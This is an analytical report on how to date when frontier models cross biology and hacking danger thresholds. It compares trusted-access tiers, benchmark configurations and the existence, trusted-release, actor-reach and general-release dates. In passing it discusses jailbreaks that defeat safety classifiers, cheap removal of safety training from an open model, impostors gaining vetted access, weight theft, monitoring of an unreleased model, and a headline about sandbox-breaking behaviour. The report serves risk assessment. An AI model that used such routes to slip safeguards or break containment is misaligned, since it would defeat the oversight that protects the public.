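Anthropic does not say which of these prohibitions a classifier enforces and which depend on the customer's agreement. The last prohibition stops only people who reveal their plans.

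### Products that show only the results

A customer can benefit from a restricted model without being able to send it requests. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, originally used Anthropic's public models. On August 21 Anthropic let its Enterprise customers run the scans on Mythos 5, and the product now uses Mythos 5.2. The customer picks the code to scan and gets a list of findings with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each fix, and customers who want to discuss one with Claude use the models their company already has access to.

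Anthropic's argument for this design is that the riskiest behavior happens when a user can steer the model directly. If customers can receive only a patch or an alert, they have no way to ask for an exploit (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Anthropic is applying the same design to security products that other companies build on Mythos. Since October it has distinguished several kinds of outside use, and each service or product needs its own approval:

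- In a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude for a client, who gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, the client uses software built on Claude for defensive work but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.
- An unconstrained product would let clients prompt the model themselves, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

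OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from building their access into products for their own clients. It runs a separate partner program for companies that want to put its cyber models into security products, so anyone who checked only the Blue and Red rules would miss those products.

Whether Claude Security should count when dating a crossing depends on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to both find and exploit vulnerabilities, and Claude Security only finds them. August 21 would therefore be the wrong trusted-release date for that level, but it could be the right one for a threshold about finding vulnerabilities at scale.

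The design also reduces misuse but does not end it, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the scans cover code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, and the announcement does not explain how the product would distinguish copied code from the customer's own.

### Access through cloud and third-party platforms

Many companies get AI models through a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, rather than directly from the developer. The same model and tier can have different rules there and become available on a different date.

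Anthropic offers all three tiers through most of these providers, but only Defense and Red Team through other companies' platforms. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires, so for now only organizations exempt from data retention can use the program there. These customers have a different configuration from others in their tier because their monitoring is different.

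Mythos becomes available through a cloud provider about five business days after Anthropic approves the customer, and some customers must also complete a form and accept an offer. First use can therefore come a week or more after the approval date.

On Bedrock, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red, each with its own product identifier. Neither model is from the GPT-6 generation, so a Red organization that uses only Bedrock may be a generation behind one that buys directly from OpenAI.

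### Government versions

In April OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, although it was in talks about access. It now has a separate application form for governments, but the published levels are still Blue and Red. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to helping defenders of essential services. State and local governments are among those eligible for subsidized access, but the subsidy does not add a configuration.

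In early June, Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Government red teams can also apply for Red Team Access on much the same terms as companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a list of the agencies it has approved.

These programs cover defensive work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. An intelligence service that used a model to break into a foreign network would violate the Daybreak rules. If any agency does this, it presumably does so under separate terms outside the public tiers.

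Anthropic has at least one separate product line for such customers. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work with classified information, and said they refuse less often when handling it. Agencies were already using the models. Claude Gov therefore belongs on the list as a configuration with fewer refusals, about ten months older than Glasswing. In the announcement, Anthropic did not specify which public model Claude Gov came from, when agencies first used it, or whether it refuses less often in biology or hacking, which is what matters for the thresholds here.

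For defense and intelligence use, most of the checklist (the model, the remaining safeguards, the tools and the start date) has to be marked "not published". A classified customer could have been the first outsider to get a capability that crosses the danger threshold, and only the developer and the government would know. Any trusted-release date should therefore be labeled "first publicly known".

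The US government also has some control over others' access. During the summer, an export-control order suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations after the government approved.

### Why the tiers do not form one ladder

The configurations cannot be ranked from most to least restricted, because the programs loosen different safeguards. Anthropic's cyber program leaves the biology blocks on in every tier, while the June plan for its life sciences program was to loosen the biology blocks and leave the cyber ones on. A vetted virologist and a vetted penetration tester both use Mythos, but each can use it for some tasks that the other cannot.

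| | Cyber blocks stay on | Cyber blocks reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Biology blocks stay on | Fable 5.2; OpenAI's general models with standard safeguards | Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program; OpenAI's models through Daybreak, on the models each tier unlocks |
| Biology blocks reduced | Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, under the June plan; probably OpenAI's biology tier, whose cyber limits are not published | Helpful-only versions, for staff and selected testers |

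No public program fills the bottom-right cell. A drug company with its own security team could qualify for both of Anthropic's programs, but Anthropic does not specify whether one account could have both sets of blocks reduced.

Each field therefore needs its own trusted-release date. For Mythos-class models, outsiders got the hacking capabilities in early April, but the first biologists got the biology capabilities between the June launch and late August. Using the April date for both could put the biology date up to about five months too early.

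The biology date could still move back to April, because Anthropic's Glasswing expansion announcement covers security and does not specify which biology safeguards Mythos Preview had. If those safeguards were off, about 50 organizations already had access to the capability, even though partners chosen to protect software had no reason to ask about viruses. The inventory should mark the status of the safeguards as unresolved.

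### Broad or narrow access

The two companies started 2026 with different views on how many defenders should get these models. OpenAI wanted access to be as broad as verification allowed. It argued that capable models from many developers, including downloadable ones, would soon be available anyway, and that defenders should have a head start. Because it is often impossible to tell from a request alone whether the sender is a defender, OpenAI put more weight on checking the sender. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, also objected to developers choosing who benefits, saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk but judged that helping defenders was worth it.

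Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. In June it argued that it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse of such a model, and that, to its knowledge, so did every other developer. A narrow release would give the maintainers of the most important software time to repair it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also believed that flaws were now being found faster than they could be checked and repaired. If so, thousands more users searching for flaws would mostly add to the backlog.

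Narrow access also caused problems. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, Axios reported, and the choice of partners affected which security companies could compete. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue closed a gap that had kept responders at the AI company Hugging Face from using frontier models during an attack on the company. Goller also thought protection should come from limiting what an AI agent can reach inside a company's network, not from models refusing requests.

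How widely to grant access depends largely on how quickly attackers get equivalent models. If they get them within months, defenders left out of a narrow program lose valuable time, but if it takes years, a small program preserves a real advantage. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI rated Astra Critical about three months later, so at least one competitor was moving faster than Anthropic expected, although OpenAI released Astra with safeguards. This favors widening access quickly, as Anthropic intended. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

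The companies' access policies have since become more alike. Anthropic now takes applications from individual researchers for Mythos, and OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a small group of Red customers. OpenAI aims for broad access, but it had also started GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber with limited groups.

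## Which configuration a published test result describes

A test score is evidence of when a danger threshold was crossed only for the configuration that was tested. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for at least three configurations: an earlier helpful-only snapshot (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training), the final Mythos 5.1, and Fable 5.1 with its safeguards running.

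Anthropic's scores come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise, but its notes on biology conflict. In the summary of its risk findings, it states that it ran every test on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In the methods section two pages later, it attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only version. The methods section is the better guide because Anthropic explains there why it switched. Refusals tended to lower scores in uplift trials, the automated CB-1 tests, and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

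| Test | Task | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | Plan how to acquire a dangerous virus, from start to finish | 0.81 and 0.87, against a mark of 0.80 | Helpful-only or final; not specified |
| Virology questions with images | Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.58; experts average 0.221 | Helpful-only or final; not specified |
| Expert ratings of uplift | Help specialists work out a catastrophic scenario | Median of 2 out of 4 from biologists | Generally helpful-only, with web search and research tools |
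| RNA sequences | Predict what a sequence does and write better ones | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| AAV shells | Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialized protein model | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 222 full exploits in 410 runs | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working attacks | 245 full exploits in 250 trials | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off |

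### The biology scores

Anthropic calls any score above 0.80 on the virology tasks "notable", but 0.80 is not the CB-1 threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Mythos Preview had already scored 0.81 and 0.94 in April, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, so using 0.80 as the crossing point would put the date in April or earlier. Anthropic concludes only that the automated results, together with its other tests, support the view that Mythos 5.1 "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

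The uplift ratings also don't fit CB-1 well. A score of 2 means the model gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. CB-1 is about people with a basic technical background, who may gain more from the same answer or may fail to use it. The experts also disagreed about Mythos 5.1. Two chemists rated it level with Mythos 5 and compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model the top score.

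Anthropic's evidence on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, comes from two versions of the model. Anthropic ran both automated tests on the final Mythos 5.1. Its mark for the RNA test is an average over eight attempts above the 75th percentile of human participants, a stricter measure than the best-of-ten result OpenAI gave for GPT-Rosalind. Mythos 5.1 passed that mark on writing sequences and beat the 90th percentile on predicting what they do.

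The human-run exercises generally used the helpful-only snapshot and provided most of the reasons for judging the model below CB-2. Participants found that it rarely had new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles, and gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic suspects these faults are worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one. If so, the exercises underestimate the help a vetted biologist gets. Anthropic saw similar faults in the final model and kept its conclusion, with "modestly" less confidence.

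### Why Fable 5.1 has no cyber scores

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build an exploit. It makes five attempts at each flaw under each of two conditions, for 410 runs. In one condition the model works until it stops, and in the other the test software tells it to keep trying if it gives up early. In 54% of the runs, Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully, meaning it could make V8 run any code it chose.

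The model starts with a known flaw and its fix, so the score measures skill at exploiting flaws, not at discovering them. The Firefox test also starts from known crashes, and it leaves out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a compromised page.

Anthropic argues that test results obtained without safeguards reflect what vetted security teams can use. But teams in the Cyber Verification Program could not use Mythos until October. The ExploitBench score also fits Red Team Access or Specialized Access better than Defense Access, because the first two cover exploit writing.

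Anthropic reports no scores for Fable 5.1 on these tests. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently on all of them, and on most interfaces the flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Fable's results were therefore nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable gives an attacker no uplift over the older model.

That conclusion applies only when the classifiers fire. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, so the user gets the new model for that work. The difference may be small. On OSS-Fuzz, which tests whether a model can find a flaw in open-source software and then exploit it, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting them, earning the top score on 17 targets against 4 for Opus 5, but Fable's classifiers block that part of the work. Still, an analyst dating a threshold for finding flaws at scale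 should not assume that Fable equals Opus 4.8.

A jailbreak would also end the equivalence, since anyone who got past the classifiers would be using the same weights as Mythos. Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

The same reasoning is weaker in biology, where flagged requests go to Opus 5. A fallback model makes the public version less capable only if the fallback is clearly weaker in the field concerned. On the virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Passing such a question to Opus 5 removes very little knowledge, so the protection has to come mostly from Opus 5's own classifiers and refusals.

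Classifiers can also lower scores in fields they are not meant to cover. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards. The tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Earlier, in July, some users were convinced that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside testing firm found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

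### From a helpful-only score to a vetted user

A vetted user's results can be better or worse than those of a helpful-only version.

Refusals lower test scores. Vetted biologists get Mythos with fewer classifier blocks, but the refusals trained into the weights remain. The effect can be large, as in Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, where a model tries to run a propaganda operation. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the helpful-only version attempted the operation but was well short of being able to run one by itself, while the fully trained version kept refusing. A score for the fully trained version would have measured only its willingness. Vetted users may meet fewer refusals than Anthropic did in that test, because their requests usually have a legitimate purpose and an impostor can pretend to have one.

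Monitoring doesn't make any single answer less useful, so no test score reflects it. But a weapon project needs help for weeks or months, and Anthropic or OpenAI can close an account partway through. A tester with a helpful-only version faces no such interruption.

More time and better tools usually improve a vetted user's results. Simply telling Mythos 5.1 to keep trying raised its average progress on ExploitBench from 11.80 to 12.61 of 16 steps. In a second version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave models 24 hours instead of two, along with reports of eight earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A biotechnology company with its own data, software and laboratory has far more to work with than the models had in that test. But Anthropic also found that getting the most out of a model is error-prone even for experienced researchers, so many customers will do worse than the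 testers did.

The version tested can differ from the version in use, too. Testers often have an earlier snapshot, and a vetted user may have a specialized model. Whether published scores apply to a specialized model depends on how the developer made it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so GPT-5.5's scores should largely apply to it. Astra's scores do not apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which is more capable.

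### An exercise with a mixed table

Anthropic lists several configurations in one benchmark table on its product page for Mythos 5.2. Three of the table's rows are good practice for working out which configuration a result describes. The column headings and the labels in front of scores are Anthropic's.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 74.6%; Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | 52.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
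| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | Mythos 5.2: 76.3% | Mythos 5.1: 61.7% | Without safeguards: 67.6% | GPT-6 Cyber: 61% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | Mythos 5.2: 89.6% | Mythos 5.1: 78.3% | Without safeguards: 81.3% | No score |

*How good is Fable 5.2 at hacking?* The table has no answer. Both cybersecurity scores under its name belong to Mythos 5.2.

The underlying model got better at finding flaws between September and November. Its score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, and both results come from Mythos, so the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos cannot explain the rise. The test covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

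The model probably improved by a little less than 22 points on research tasks. The 52.6% and 74.6% are both Fable scores with safeguards on, and Anthropic loosened the safeguards in between. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Some of the gain could come from tasks that Fable 5.1 had to hand over. The safeguards now lower the score on this test by only 0.7 points, and they lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by about five, so most of the 22-point gain should still be real improvement.

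The CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% and 61% don't show whether Mythos 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6 Cyber because, according to a footnote, each company's score comes from different tasks. GPT-6 Cyber's column is also headed Astra, which is a different model.

On these tests, Mythos 5.1 was not the strongest hacking model Anthropic offered before November. Opus 5.5, from the class below, beat it on both cybersecurity rows when Anthropic turned off Opus 5.5's safeguards. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 too, so a search for the first trusted access to a given skill has to include that model.

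The footnote about safeguards covers only the Fable and Opus scores. The table does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were running when Astra scored 68.1%. News coverage has the same gap. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and that the released version blocked exploit creation, so the released version could not have earned that score. The score also does not show that Astra is nearly twice as good as Mythos 5.1, which scored 54%, because Anthropic counted only full exploits, used the benchmark's standard software, and warned that its results may not be comparable with other developers' entries.

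### Test dates and publication dates

Test results are usually weeks old when they are published. On November 9, the day Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of the model's skill at AI research. METR had written down its findings almost seven weeks earlier, on September 23, after testing an early snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. An analyst who knew only the release date would miss that a version of Mythos 5.2 was already running in September.

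METR had access to Mythos 5.1 over ten business days before the September 1 release, so a working snapshot existed by about the middle of August. This access does not show that the snapshot had dangerous biology or hacking skills, because METR was testing something else.

Developers' own announcements have the same delay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the models designed three working electronic devices and checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The risk report Anthropic published in August covers its models as of July 15.

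System cards also change after release. OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 because it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix. An inventory entry should therefore give the configuration tested, the date of the card, and the date of the test if the developer published one.

### Designations made as a precaution

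Developers often announce that they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The announcement gives the day the developer decided to act, but the model may have crossed the threshold before or after that day, or not at all.

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to release with ordinary protections. After that launch, it decided to put stricter protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them (Anthropic's report on the protections). It wanted to have them ready before they were necessary and to start improving them. The date they took effect, in May 2025, therefore depended on when Opus 4 was ready to launch.

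Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from any model they had tried. But Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, and said it might return to the old ones if not. According to its report, determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so the uncertainty is greatest around the date an analyst wants.

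Once the necessary protections are in place, a developer has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic notes in the September card that it may spend less time discussing the question in that case. Its cautious wording on whether Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities is an example. A precautionary label can pass from model to model without anyone working out which one first crossed the threshold.

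OpenAI was more definite about Astra. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". Astra therefore had the capability by that day, and probably in August as well, unless OpenAI improved the model in between. There was no firmer second statement for Opus 4 at launch, so the May 2025 date should be labeled "precautionary".

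Strict safeguards are also weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but gave it the same broad biology blocks as Mythos 5, which go beyond those on Opus 5. Someone who saw only the blocks might conclude that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same negative judgment on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages about an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on problems involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a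 team of bacteriophage experts. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

The passages name the model only as "Claude Mythos 5.2", without specifying its configuration. In September, participants in the comparable exercise generally used a helpful-only snapshot, so an analyst should confirm the version before applying these figures to the Mythos that vetted biologists use. Some of the teams' difficulties also came from the software around the model, and a customer with better tools might avoid them.

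Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put the model above it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The lack of a stated cutoff is a strong objection for anyone trying to date a crossing. Working days saved rose by nearly 80% in one generation, and outsiders cannot tell how much further that number would have to rise to cross the threshold.

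## Choosing which configuration's date counts

Even when every test result is matched to a configuration, there can be up to four possible crossing dates, and which one counts depends on why someone needs it. A team protecting model weights from theft wants to know when the capability first existed. Someone settling a public forecast usually wants to know when anyone could use it. Each date needs an exact definition, because small differences in wording can move it by months.

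### Defining the four dates

A threat model h specifies a set of actors P and a capability level θ (theta), the amount of help those actors need. It also implies the number of days d for which they need it. Each configuration c gives an amount of help u(c) and is open to a set of users A(c). D stands for the developer's staff and the testers it selects.

| Date | The first day on which some configuration c meets these conditions |
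|---|---|
| Existence | u(c) ≥ θ |
| Trusted release | u(c) ≥ θ, and A(c) includes someone outside D |
| Actor reach | u(c) ≥ θ, and someone in P can use c for at least d days, starting that day |
| General release | u(c) ≥ θ, and A(c) includes anyone who signs up |

The actor-reach row leaves out A(c) because that set contains only people the developer has admitted. Someone who steals an account or the weights can use a configuration without belonging to A(c).

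The amount of help also depends on who is asking. In Anthropic's September exercises, users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't know how carried them forward. So u(c) is the help c gives someone in P, and the same configuration can be past the threshold for a team of specialists but short of it for a beginner.

All four rows require u(c) ≥ θ, so no date can come before the existence date. A configuration open to anyone who signs up is also open to people outside D, so trusted release comes before general release or on the same day. Actor reach usually falls between those two, and it cannot come after general release if people in P can sign up and the configuration stays available for at least d days. The usual order is therefore existence, trusted release, actor reach, general release.

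Changing d can move the actor-reach date by months, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has a capable snapshot on June 1 and gives it to vetted laboratories on September 1. On September 20 it unknowingly approves an impostor, whose account it closes 45 days later, and on February 1 it opens the model to everyone. If the weapon project needs 30 days of help (d = 30), the actor-reach date is September 20, though nobody could confirm it until October 20. If the project needs 90 days, the impostor loses access too soon and the date moves to February 1.

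Real values of d are hard to find. In May 2025 Anthropic withheld the details of its biological threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, and it said it was still unsure how long an attacker needs access. An analyst should give the actor-reach date for at least two values of d, such as a month and a year.

### When the order breaks

The true existence date always comes first, but the published one may not, because analysts usually get it from a test that can miss the capability.

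Suppose a developer tests the helpful-only version of its general model and finds it below θ, then trains a specialized biology version that is better at laboratory work and is above θ. Vetted laboratories could be using the specialized version while the only published result puts the model below the threshold. If a later test finds the capability, the recorded existence date will come after the trusted release. The fix is to move that date back to the day the specialized version first had the capability or, if that day is unpublished, to "no later than its release".

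Specialization can add real skill, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI had already rated the general model, Astra, as Critical, so the specialized version did not cross the threshold first. That risk is greater when the general model is just below a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model the company fine-tunes from one rated below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. That exception works only if someone notices the gain, and OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

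Developers can also test a model after giving outsiders access to it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A footnote allows an exception for low-risk deployments, such as to "a small number of trusted testers", if Google's reviewers judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a danger level. Google could therefore share a model that is past its biology threshold before running the tests that would show it. Sharing it only with testers would not count as trusted release, because testers belong to D. But testers are only an example in the footnote, and a small program for vetted customers might also qualify for the exception.

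Downloadable models are a different case. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate how capable a system may become from who may have it, the same distinction that separates the existence date from the other three. They argue that a safety test of one released model does not carry over to the versions other people derive from it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. This result matters little to a developer who already tested a helpful-only version, and it is weaker evidence about whether outsiders can add new dangerous skills. But because refusals can be removed so cheaply, trusted release, actor reach and general release will usually fall on nearly the same day for a downloadable model past θ, and the developer cannot take the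 model back.

The trusted-release date can also depend on who counts as a tester. Roughly 50,000 contractors rated Anthropic's models without the biological-weapons classifiers running. Anthropic describes the work of such contractors as including safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which supports putting them in D, but that is far more people than the phrase "selected testers" suggests. If they count as outsiders, the trusted-release date for any model with CB-1 capabilities that they could use without those classifiers moves back to the day they got it. Anyone who publishes a trusted-release date should specify who is in D.

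A general release may never lead to actor reach. If the developer or an order like the summer's export-control suspension withdraws the model within d days, even people who signed up on the first day will not have had it long enough.

### The case for the existence date

Thieves can copy a model from the day its weights exist, whatever the developer plans to release. Anthropic therefore set conditions in the May 2025 version of its policy on whether it could "deploy or store" a model. Defenders and governments also need time to prepare, and they can work out how much they had from the date the weights first existed.

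OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest example. When OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, it had not released the model, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company added monitoring that day to every use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. The monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI took these measures because of what an unreleased model might be able to do, so it would make little sense to date the crossing from when the first customer gets access.

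Two possible objections to using the date a model first exists are that outsiders cannot see that date and that a model kept inside a company helps no attacker. Google partly agrees with the second. It requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment, and considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against misuse by its own staff. Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it explained why its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Its biological threat models involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft.

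That argument works for CB-1, where the danger comes from many amateurs, but it is weaker for hacking or novel weapons, where one capable team with a stolen copy might be enough. A thief could also post the weights online, which would produce the large number of users after all. As for visibility, few people need the exact day. OpenAI's August and September statements about Astra leave only a few weeks of uncertainty, little enough to judge whether security was ready.

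### The case for the trusted-release date

Before trusted release, everyone who can use the dangerous configuration works for the developer or tests the model on its behalf. Afterwards, safety also depends on how customers behave and how well they protect their accounts.

The evidence for safety changes at the same point. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required systems open to the public to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards. It instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring for "sufficiently trusted users". OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards a developer can rely on. The developer must then show that the people who get access will not use the model in a way that presents the risk, which no test of the model can prove because it depends on how those people behave.

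Developers can fairly object that this date seems to put a careful release to a few dozen laboratories in the same class as a public one. If regulators adopted it, a company might see less reason to vet users. Google explicitly takes scale into account, on the grounds that small private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large public ones.

Reporting two dates answers most of the complaint. For Mythos-class models and CB-1, vetted biologists probably had trusted access by late August, while the public still gets the version with classifiers. Publishing both the trusted-release date and "no general release yet" shows how long the developer has kept the capability from the public. This gives credit for vetting without hiding that some people already had access.

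The date is also harder to establish than an announcement suggests. It is unclear which biology safeguards the Glasswing partners had on Mythos Preview. The same is true of Mythos 5, because Anthropic's system card summary mentions only "relevant safeguards lifted" for them.

### The case for the actor-reach date

Harm requires a person who intends it, a capable model and enough time, and only the actor-reach date depends on all three. The time requirement is well supported. Anthropic drew on consultations with biosecurity experts when it focused on attackers who need persistent guidance, and it did not design its 2025 protections to stop someone from extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent. For attackers who need persistent guidance, a stolen account that works for one afternoon would not change the actor-reach date.

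Almost nobody can observe when an impostor gains approval, because the impostor will not announce it and a developer that catches one may keep quiet. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues, however, that when people use a model through the developer's own service, small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for hacking, where attacks leave traces and tend to grow. It is less convincing for a biological weapon, because a team could spend a year on a single project without any smaller attack along the way, making requests that look like ordinary research.

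An analyst can still limit the range of possible actor-reach dates. If nobody has stolen the weights or reached the model through D, the date cannot be earlier than trusted release. It cannot be later than general release unless the model is withdrawn early. The likely date within that range depends on how often vetting fails and accounts leak, which has to be estimated separately. Analysts should report the range with its assumptions, because a single day would be false precision unless investigators have found a real case.

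### The case for the general-release date

Anyone can check a general release by signing up, so its date does not depend on a secret test, a customer list or an opinion about vetting. The general release date also suits dangers that grow with the number of users, since that is when access jumps from thousands of people to millions.

The main fault of using the date of general release without classifiers is that it leaves out everyone admitted earlier. That date may also never arrive. Anthropic has released three generations of Fable with classifiers around the weights, and it could keep doing so indefinitely while giving Mythos to more and more vetted users. A forecast that depended only on general release might stay unresolved for years after thousands of outsiders had the capability.

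This fault is less serious for CB-1, because a few hundred biologists in known institutions add little to the number of amateurs who might try to make a known weapon. It is serious for CB-2, because the first dangerous team could come from the early users.

A publicly posted jailbreak that reliably defeats Fable's classifiers can also amount to an unannounced general release. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak when it released Fable 5.1. The effect of one would depend on how much it weakens the model and how long it works. Some jailbreaks significantly reduce a model's ability, which can bring u(c) back below θ. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks. If a weapon project takes many months, a jailbreak that lasts two weeks would count as a brief general release but would not lead to actor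 reach.

### Who can reach a tier under CB-1 and CB-2

The two biology thresholds name very different actors, and trusted access affects them differently.

CB-1 is about people with basic technical training, while most trusted-access programs vet organizations. For the 2025 exemptions, Anthropic required an established relationship with the customer, which an amateur working alone would not have had. It then checked that the organization was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's usage rules.

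The exclusion isn't complete. Many people in university laboratories have the education that CB-1 describes, and an approved institution may let technicians and students use the model. They fall outside P because they don't want a weapon. So vetting works against CB-1 actors mainly by excluding outsiders, and institutions have to deal with the rare malicious employee themselves.

One such employee would set the actor-reach date as defined above, but would change the overall risk very little if the danger comes from large numbers of users. For CB-1, the definition works better if it says "at least n people in P" instead of "someone in P", where n is the number the threat model assumes. Trusted release then hardly affects the date, which will fall close to general release or to the day a jailbreak or a supply of stolen accounts becomes widely available.

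CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual attackers, but its example, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, could also describe a small biotechnology company. The money, trained staff and laboratory that make a CB-2 team dangerous would also make its application for trusted access look credible. CB-2 actors may therefore be able to get access by applying for it, and actor reach for CB-2 could come soon after trusted release. This inference is based on the definitions and the entry rules rather than on any reported attempt, so it needs testing.

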